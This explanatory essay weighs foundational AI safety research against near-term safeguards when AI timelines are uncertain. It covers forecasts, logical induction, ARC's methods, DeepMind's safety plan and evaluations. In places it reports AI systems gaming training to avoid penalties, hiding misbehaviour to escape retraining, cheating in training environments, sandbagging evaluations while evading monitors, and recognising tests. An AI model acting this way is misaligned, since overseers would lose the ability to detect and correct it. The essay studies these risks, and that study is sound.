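# Choosing between long-term foundational research and near-term AI safety work when time may be short

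## What is the choice, and why does it depend on when AI arrives?

AI safety researchers study how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and above all how to keep systems far more capable than today's under human direction. Some develop theories of what such systems are and how they reason, which could take decades. Others build tests and safeguards for the models that companies are selling now. None of them knows when AI will become powerful enough for their work to matter most, so they have to choose projects without knowing how much time they have.

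Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects because she cannot do both well in one working life. The first is a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, which would explain what it means for a machine to pursue a goal and under what conditions it would let people correct it. She would choose this project if she had fifty years ahead of her. The second is a test for deception in current language models, the AI behind chatbots. She believes an AI company could be using the test within two years.

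Either choice could turn out badly. If AI powerful enough to take over arrives in four years, the theory will consist of early results that no engineer can use, while the test, whatever its faults, will be running. If it arrives in forty, she would have had time to get most of the way through the theory, but companies may by then build AI on principles nobody has thought of yet, and the test may have nothing left to apply to. Waiting to find out when AI will arrive will not help much. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up before the events happen. She also can't be sure that either project will succeed, since the theory might never work out and a test that catches today's models might miss a cleverer one.

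### The terms of the problem

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation quickly, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress, or by taking over if it is misaligned (if its aims conflict with what people want). This threshold is close to the one Ord uses. He chose it because plans that come to fruition after that point are likely to be badly disrupted, which makes it the point that matters for choosing a project or a career. He admits that the threshold is vague, and compares crossing it to hiking into a cloud, where hikers can't name the step at which they entered but were clearly outside in the morning and inside by noon.

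An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. In conversation, people often reduce it to a single year, usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The researcher needs the whole distribution because her two projects depend on different parts of it.

The deadline is the last moment at which a research result can still change how transformative AI is built or handled. It need not be the day transformative AI arrives. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the events people mean when they talk about the time remaining. These include the first system with some stated ability, the first large effects in the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research without humans involved, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. The list also includes a "Point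 of No Return", after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. This is the closest to a research deadline, and it could pass before anything dramatic is visible. Ord, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in the summer of 2026, treated the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match people's. Some projects have an earlier deadline. If the deception test is meant for the first AI systems that do research without supervision, it will be late if it is finished after those systems start work.

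The payoff lag is the time between starting a project and its result being used, including the time other people need to adopt it, which is easy to leave out. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and get it printed, and then a further year or more before enough readers act on it. Likewise, the researcher's two years for the deception test must include persuading a company to run it, and the fifty years for the theory must include turning theorems into something an engineer can build.

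If a project started today has a payoff lag of *L* years and the deadline is *D* years away, the result comes in time only if *L* is smaller than *D*. She can estimate *L* roughly, but she knows *D* only as a probability distribution, so she can work out only the probability that *D* exceeds *L*. That probability may be high for a lag of two years and low for a lag of fifty, but its value in each case depends on whose forecast she accepts.

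Foundational research is work on the basic concepts and theory of safe AI that may not be used for many years. Near-term work is safety work that people can test on current systems and use within about three years.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Many people would simply call her theory "long-term" and her test "near-term". Those labels carry several meanings at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers on AI ethics and policy used them, and found the meaning shifting even inside a single definition. One author had defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone pulled the pair apart into four dimensions:

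- **Capabilities:** whether the work concerns present AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether it concerns problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether it concerns harms of every size or gives priority to especially large ones.

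Each is a matter of degree. As measures of time, "near" and "long" could refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity, on their account, have more to do with why people choose the problems they work on.

Conflating the four has led people to argue past each other. In an example from Prunkl and Whittlestone, Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Oren Etzioni disputed this by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger already, and arguing about dates could not settle that.

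The researcher's two projects differ most in payoff lag, which is how long a piece of research takes to become useful. Payoff lag is not one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, because they were sorting the problems people study. The projects also differ on two of those dimensions, capabilities and certainty. The test deals with models that exist, while the theory deals with systems that may exist one day, and she can run the test this week and see whether it works. The projects do not differ on extremity, since she would do either one out of fear of a catastrophe.

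Keeping it separate lets us describe cases that the two labels hide, such as present systems whose effects last a very long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention that unfair algorithms already in use could produce irreversible inequality, and that products that need a lot of data could permanently change what people expect of privacy. Safety work on present systems can also have lasting effects. A deception test built for a 2026 model could produce a method of measurement, a record of how deception changes from one generation of models to the next, and a habit of testing before release, all of which could outlast the model.

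Theoretical research can also be useful before it is finished. An incomplete theory of goal-directed systems might produce only a sharper definition of deception, but whoever designs next year's test could use it. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord wrote that specialist research can also show early on whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention, and can give a subject enough academic standing to attract many more people.

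Some people who expect AI soon still work on theory. In the public lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) predicted much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. His main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical fallback in case present alignment methods fail completely.

### How the forecasts stand

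Forecasters disagree about the date and often forecast different events, so each number should appear with its definition. In March 2026 Ord published his own distribution and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. The same essay cited a later forecast by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, and a survey of thousands of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in 2022 and again in 2023. The newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which Kokotajlo's group revised its dates on 10 November. The 80% intervals in the table leave out the earliest and latest tenths of each distribution.

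| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gives it in March 2026 | AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task | 27% by 2028; median 2030; 10% beyond about 25 years |
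| Erdil, as Ord gives it in March 2026 | AI that fully automates remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2022 and 2023, as Ord reports | Machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 80% intervals from years to centuries |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

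The researchers surveyed disagreed widely, and their timelines shortened by about 30% in the year between the two rounds, as Ord notes. Even the later round is now about three years old.

The distributions from March are very wide, even Kokotajlo's, which is the earlier one. His most likely year was 2028, but he thought it much more likely than not that the AI would come later than that. Ord divides Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential terms, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Ord's own curve has a similar shape but extends further into later years, with about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. He still gave 2038 as his median when he spoke to Wiblin, though he would not rule out arrival within nine months.

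Kokotajlo's March figures are now out of date. His group had been moving its dates earlier all year, moderately at first. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before. By November, every author in the group expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi records that Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030.

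Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the better AI speeds it up again, arrival dates could come forward very fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, worked out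 that naively extrapolating this loop gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

There are reasons to be cautious about the new dates. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central inference. A few days later, OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small rise in the rate of progress on a similar measure (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance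 of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A pause by companies or governments would push the deadline back.

Recent progress gives a reason to suspect that the later forecasts are too late. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. Eighteen months of progress cannot, however, refute Erdil's median of 2045.

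The researcher faces serious forecasts that range from next year to the second half of the century. In 2014, Ord based his essay for the Global Priorities Project on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers). He planned for most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. A project that needed fifteen years to produce useful results would have done so well before then, but if it started today, its results would come after even Ord's own median of 2038.

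## What research might take decades, and why do some think it necessary?

The researcher's theory of goal-directed systems belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of such systems. Two other programmes have similar ambitions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, aims to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure, without relying on watching it run. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wants to know when two minds that learn about the same world must end up with the same concepts. All three programmes have produced theorems, but these are still a long way from a safeguard an AI company could use.

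### Agent foundations and logical induction

An AI that rewrites part of its own program, or designs a successor, has to form beliefs about what code will do before running it. The standard theory of rational belief doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A real reasoner who hasn't done the calculation should give 7 a probability of about 10%.

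The five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was then the best-known home of agent foundations and has since changed its strategy. Their answer treats beliefs as prices in a market for mathematical statements that opens once a day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a belief of 75%. A slow process of deduction produces theorems over time, for example every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters by day *n*. The aim is to price statements accurately before they are proved or disproved.

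A trader is a rule that reads the price history each day and places orders. Its computing time on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value in each "world" that the theorems published so far allow, where a world marks each statement true or false. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all allowed worlds, have a floor but no ceiling. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits it.

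If a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day, risking a limited sum until the proof appears and gaining 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If a theorem then establishes that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, whichever it is.

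The main theorem is that a computer program can meet the criterion, whatever the process of deduction. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. For any one trader, find prices at which it does not want to trade. Such prices exist because the definition requires orders to change smoothly with prices, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.
2. List all the permitted traders and merge them into a single "supertrader" that takes in more of them each day.
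3. Each day, set prices at which the supertrader does not want to trade. No trader on the list can then exploit the market.

The smoothness requirement also deals with the paradox of a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The statement is worth buying below 50 cents and worth selling at 50 or above. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at that point, no price would be stable, but a stable price exists when they switch gradually.

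Other properties can be proved by showing that a trader could keep making money if the property failed. Suppose the price of some conjecture dropped below 40 cents and rose above 60 infinitely often. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. No trader can do that to a logical inductor, so every price eventually settles. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a far-off digit of π, if those digits really are hard to predict, and that it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

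Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. They also prove that a market would still be a logical inductor if someone changed its prices on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the machine's beliefs on any particular day, and an engineer would need such a guarantee.

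Besides a theory of belief, the researcher would also need an account of how a machine should act on its beliefs, how it should model itself as part of the world it reasons about, and when it would let people correct it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lists the second of these, "embedded agency", among current research areas. Its open problems include self-reference, limited resources, keeping reasoning stable, and the lack of a clear boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

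Progress is slow partly because nobody knows what a solution would look like. Researchers studying logical uncertainty listed properties that a good reasoner should have, then checked whether those properties were compatible. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and the logical induction criterion came 66 years later. Each of the remaining problems may also need to be defined before it can be solved.

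### Explaining neural networks without sampling

ARC works on the kind of AI that companies already build. In his essay *Returning to ARC*, Christiano points out that he can give GPT-5.6 randomly generated mathematics problems and find that it solves most of them, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing the network. He can only measure it by running the model and counting, and counting fails when the behaviour that matters is extremely rare.

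The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so finding one by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million attempts in total, and multiply the results.

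ARC calls an estimate that works from structure in this way "mechanistic". It has not formally defined the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. If a network returns 1 on a hundred test inputs, a researcher using ordinary sampling would conclude that it nearly always returns 1. With a mechanistic method, the researcher would count those hundred results but conclude nothing about other inputs without a structural reason. This caution is useful when a model behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere.

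A sampling method that runs a network *N* times has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always match or beat this error in about the same time if it has a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation is for a computer to use, and may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC aims only to match sampling in the worst case because it expects a method that does so to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

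ARC has confirmed a simple case, in which the network's layers are all very wide (*n* neurons each) and its connection strengths are random. The task is to find the network's average output for inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. The method tracks summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulant is the mean, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure patterns among three or more variables at once.

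The cumulants of the inputs are known, since every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. The method uses them to estimate the cumulants of the first layer, then works through the network layer by layer until it reaches the mean of the output. It never runs an input through the network. There are infinitely many cumulants, so the method stops at order *d*, the largest whole number for which *n*ᵈ is less than *N*. If each layer has *n* = 1,000 neurons and the competing sampling method is allowed *N* = 10 million samples, *d* is 2, and the method keeps only means, variances and covariances.

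In 2025 ARC had an experimental demonstration and a proof sketch. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the method is substantially more efficient than sampling.

A network with random connections has not learned anything, however. By 2025, ARC had only partly solved one small trained case, a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. It does not expect cumulants to be enough there, because training can put the important patterns in the high-order cumulants that the method discards. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team had earlier worked on estimating rare outputs, where methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling, and then went back to these simpler networks to build a theory.

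*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists what is still missing from the center's research. ARC eventually plans to watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, use the record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch training because a finished network may be impossible to read. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might hide its workings just as well.

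He admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure, and he thinks continued failure to find one would be a bad sign. ARC has spent very little time on real-world data or on what behaviour to train towards, and he expects it to be years before anyone can test methods for choosing that behaviour. Another tool would detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet stated that goal as a precise conjecture.

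*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time staff are doing this work. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks the agenda rests on two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds.

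### Natural abstractions

Suppose people instruct an AI to protect forests. The instruction works only if something inside the AI corresponds to what they mean by a tree. Wentworth hypothesizes that the structure of the world would lead any capable learner to form many ordinary concepts. If that is right, even a very alien mind would have a concept of a tree, and engineers could look for it and use it to define the AI's goals.

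In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about when two learners' concepts must correspond. The learners make the same predictions but explain what they see with different hidden variables, *X* for the first and *Y* for the second. *X* determines *Y* if the observations can be split into two parts that meet two conditions. First, anyone who knows *X* learns nothing more about one part from the other. Second, *Y* can be worked out from either part alone.

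The proof starts by fixing the value of *X*, which makes the two parts independent. Anything calculated from one part is then independent of anything calculated from the other. Since *Y* can be calculated from either part, it is independent of itself, and only a constant is independent of itself. So *X* determines *Y*.

A variable with both properties is called a "natural latent". If two learners each have one, each can translate the other's into its own terms. The bias of a bent coin is nearly a natural latent. If 2,000 tosses are split into two halves, neither half helps to predict the other once the bias is known, and either half alone usually reveals the bias to within about three percentage points. Since real cases meet the conditions only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions of the theorem that tolerate small errors.

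A coin's bias is much simpler than the concepts that matter for safety. Researchers would have to show that concepts such as consent or wellbeing even roughly meet the theorem's conditions, then find the matching variables inside a trained network, and then make the AI's goals refer to them. The theorem also assumes that the two learners predict the same things. A superhuman AI would predict many things that people can't, so it might use different concepts to describe the world.

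### The argument that foundations are necessary

Some researchers think these programmes should start now, even though they are far from use, partly because they doubt that current methods will keep working. The Alignment Research Center expects modern training techniques to produce severe misalignment if companies scale them up far enough. When developers find bad behaviour today, they penalise it in training. Christiano worries that this could produce a model that still pursues reward by any available means but has learned to avoid penalties. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

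Current methods could fail together, so having many of them gives less protection than it would if they failed independently. Attempts to shape what models learn would all fail if capable models end up gaming their training however it is set up. Monitoring would fail once people cannot recognise a harmful action even when another AI points it out. Better detection would still work, but it might only reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

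Such a failure might also be permanent. If a model's goal is to avoid penalties, keeping people from noticing what it has done and retraining it would serve that goal, and a powerful, widely used model might be able to do this permanently. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they might not get a second attempt. If people did catch the problem in time and slowed development, Christiano expects they would gain months or years. He thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Much of that time would be spent on emergencies, so he wants the slow thinking done beforehand.

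The rest of the argument is about concepts. If the researcher's deception test finds nothing wrong with a new model, the model may be honest or it may have recognised the test. Christiano says that current systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. Repeating the test would not tell her which explanation is right. To find out, she needs to know what deception consists of inside a network and how to look for it, which she cannot learn from behavioural test scores.

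This is a good argument for doing some foundational work, but it doesn't show that such work is necessary. By Christiano's own estimates, existing methods probably don't fail in this fundamental way, though he thinks people could still apply them badly. He says most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he thinks very few other projects can match. The argument about concepts also isn't specific to mathematics. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks seek the same knowledge, and Christiano regards the most ambitious of that research as similar to ARC's, though less likely to succeed.

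### Objections, and a more modest defence

Theorists often have no experiment that could prove them wrong. A proof that logical inductors exist, for example, doesn't establish that resisting exploitation by fast traders is the right standard for a safe AI. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the speed limit on traders partly for mathematical convenience. The best evidence for their criterion is that it implies many properties that earlier writers had proposed separately. This is some reason to think they found a real concept, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

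The objection applies less to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which can compare its estimates with those from sampling to see which are more accurate. ARC says it has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Christiano thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A failed test on trained networks would be useful evidence, but researchers would learn much less about the AI systems people worry about from a success on random networks.

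Theorists may also formalise the wrong thing. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle allowed the "explanation" of a network to state the answer without giving any account of the structure. ARC fixed this by requiring the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. It is encouraging that ARC caught the mistake by thinking, but the mistake was in its own definition. A mistake about what future AI will be like would be much harder to catch. Theorists once studied mostly hypothetical agents, and then companies built large language models. Christiano answers that his 2016 post guessing what transformative AI would look like is a good description of AI in 2026. But researchers choosing an agenda today can't know whether their guesses will hold up as well as his did.

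This research has also had little practical use so far. "Logical Induction" describes its own algorithm as impractical, and ARC's successes so far concern networks that perform no task. The research has most clearly helped other theorists. ARC explains its notion of probability by imagining a gambler with limited computing power who bets on logical facts. This is very close to the picture behind logical induction, although ARC does not use the theorem.

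Some supporters of mathematical safety work argue more modestly that it is useful even if foundations are not necessary. They note that much current research on machine learning safety investigates problems that theorists identified years earlier, and that theoretical arguments have shaped policy debates. This is a fair reason to have theorists in the field, but it supports the early work of naming a problem and making it precise more than it supports spending decades completing a theory.

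They also argue that controlling the first human-level systems is a different task from controlling vastly superhuman ones. Makeshift methods, helped by laws and limits on use, might be enough for the first task for a decade or two while mathematicians work on the second, harder one. The weak point is the length of that interval, which Christiano expects to be only months or years. The forecasts of November 2026 also leave little time between human-level research ability and systems far beyond it. A deliberate slowdown could lengthen the interval, so this part of the defence depends heavily on what governments do.

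Their last argument is that foundational work takes little away from the rest of the field, because good mathematicians are not always good machine learning engineers and near-term safety work is not badly short of money. Five respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey contradict the claim about money, naming lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck in preparing for dangerous AI capabilities. Whether the claim about skills holds depends on the person. A pure mathematician may have no comparable near-term project to give up, but a researcher who could build a deception test gives that up if she chooses theory.

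### What specialists said in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about both sides of this trade-off. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of key papers in those areas, to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. For each area, respondents marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

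- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
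| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report what it knows, including things it would otherwise conceal. Christiano has long been interested in it, and its importance score is a full point above its tractability score, as one would expect of valuable slow research. The gap is 0.78 for iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme in which weaker AI systems help to train stronger ones. But the widest gap, two points, is for access control, which protects a model from theft and misuse, and six of the ten widest gaps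 were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security. An important problem can be hard to make progress on in two years because it needs a lot of engineering, even if it needs no new theory.

Only a few people rated each area, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as a rough guide. Eight people rated eliciting latent knowledge. If one of them had scored its importance as 1 instead of 5, the average would have fallen by half a point, halving the gap. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether raters favoured their own fields.

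The tractability question also puts slow work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A project that needs twenty years should score badly when the question allows two, so its low score is no evidence that it would fail. The importance ratings for agent foundations are harder to explain this way, because that question had no time limit. Respondents were told to imagine the problems solved and the solutions in use, and they still rated embedded agency and decision theory below the areas on deception and latent knowledge. But respondents chose broad categories before rating the areas within them, and the category that contains embedded agency also covers formal verification and control theory, so some of its eleven raters may have been specialists in those subjects.

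## What safety work can be ready in a few years, and could it be enough?

An AI company may need working safeguards long before anyone finishes a theory of goal-directed systems. Google DeepMind built its safety plan around that possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from "Exceptional AGI". In the paper, this term means AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

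### DeepMind's argument

Shah and colleagues assume that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. They point out that forecasts differ widely and that forecasters have done badly. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, for example, moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years, and in a review of 95 predictions about AI, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Shah and colleagues consider "short timelines" plausible, by which they mean that such AI arrives before the end of this decade.

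They then divide safety research into two kinds. Anytime mitigations are measures that developers can apply to AI systems whenever they need them, without waiting for a theoretical advance. The other kind is foundational research, which might make AI safer in the end but which their paper leaves out of scope. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capable of severe harm may arrive before 2030, or much later.
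2. A developer cannot wait to see severe harm before preparing for it.
3. A developer therefore needs safeguards that it can put in place at short notice.
4. Foundational research may not supply any in time.
5. Developers can quickly add measures that fit the way they already train models.
6. AI abilities grow without large sudden jumps, so developers can test these measures on each generation of models and repair them before the next.
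7. A developer's main safety plan should therefore rely on anytime mitigations.

The November 2026 forecasts make the first premise easier to accept than it was in April 2025. The fifth and sixth premises are weaker. A measure can be quick to apply and still fail, so the argument shows that developers need measures ready, but not that those measures will work. The fifth premise also assumes that companies will keep building AI much as they do now.

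On the sixth, Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to computing power and research effort, but deliberately make no such assumption about calendar time. They think AI could speed up its own development so much that people would have very little time to react. Each generation might then be only slightly more capable than the last, but arrive before anyone had finished testing the previous one. Behaviour could also change suddenly while abilities grow smoothly. For example, a model that gets a little better at telling tests from real use might start to behave differently in the two.

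The conclusion applies to a developer's main plan. Shah and colleagues say that slower research, such as agent foundations, is also worth funding. The researcher choosing between a theory and a deception test isn't setting the plan for a frontier AI company. If DeepMind and its rivals are all doing near-term work, that might be a reason for her to do something else.

### Overseeing models during training

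In much of modern training, a model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so mistaken scores lead the model to learn the wrong behaviour. Scoring gets harder as models become more capable than the people who judge them. For example, a person watching AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, may not be able to tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a blunder.

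Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", which aims to produce the score a human judge would give if she understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect on them without limit. In one version, two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of the judge. If one copy slips a subtle flaw into its answer, the other can point it out, and the judge can mark down an answer that would otherwise have fooled her. This works only if exposing flaws is easier than hiding them and the judge can follow the criticism. Shah and colleagues admit that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

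Some oversight is more mundane. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after researchers found unwanted behaviour. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, the simulated tasks on which it practised, according to an Axios report relayed by the Romanian news site HotNews.ro in *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*. Some tasks offered chances to cheat, and others were set up wrongly. Repairing a faulty task needs no new theory, but one in ten is a high rate of error, and the review may have missed other faults.

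OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training.

The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor noticed 80 of them. Astra would get half as many flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor was just as good, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor noticed only 40. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, part of the drop in flags may come from weaker detection. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some of the improvement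 is probably real.

### Testing for dangerous abilities and hidden aims

To build a dangerous-capability test, researchers pick a specific way AI could help cause a disaster, turn it into a set of tasks, and choose in advance the score at which they would start to worry. If a model scores below that, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause that harm, whatever its aims. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards.

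Astra crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies of the model, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Shah and colleagues had warned in April 2025 that developers might soon be unable to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. Seventeen months later, OpenAI could no longer make that argument about hacking.

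Once a model is able to cause harm, researchers need to know whether it would. A deceptive model would lie if asked, so they need other ways to detect the problem. One way to test a detection method is to train or instruct a model to misbehave in a known way, then see whether the method finds the fault. Researchers can't check a method this way on ordinary models, because they don't already know what faults those models have.

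So far the results are not very reassuring. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. A low score on a dangerous-capability test might come from a model that is hiding what it can do. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it is good evidence that the model can do so but much weaker evidence that it is inclined to.

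Models also often write that they suspect they are being tested. In a November OpenAI study, six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The range was 4.6% to 23.5% in the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. The researcher's deception test would therefore need tasks that look like ordinary work, and she would have to keep updating them as models got better at recognising tests.

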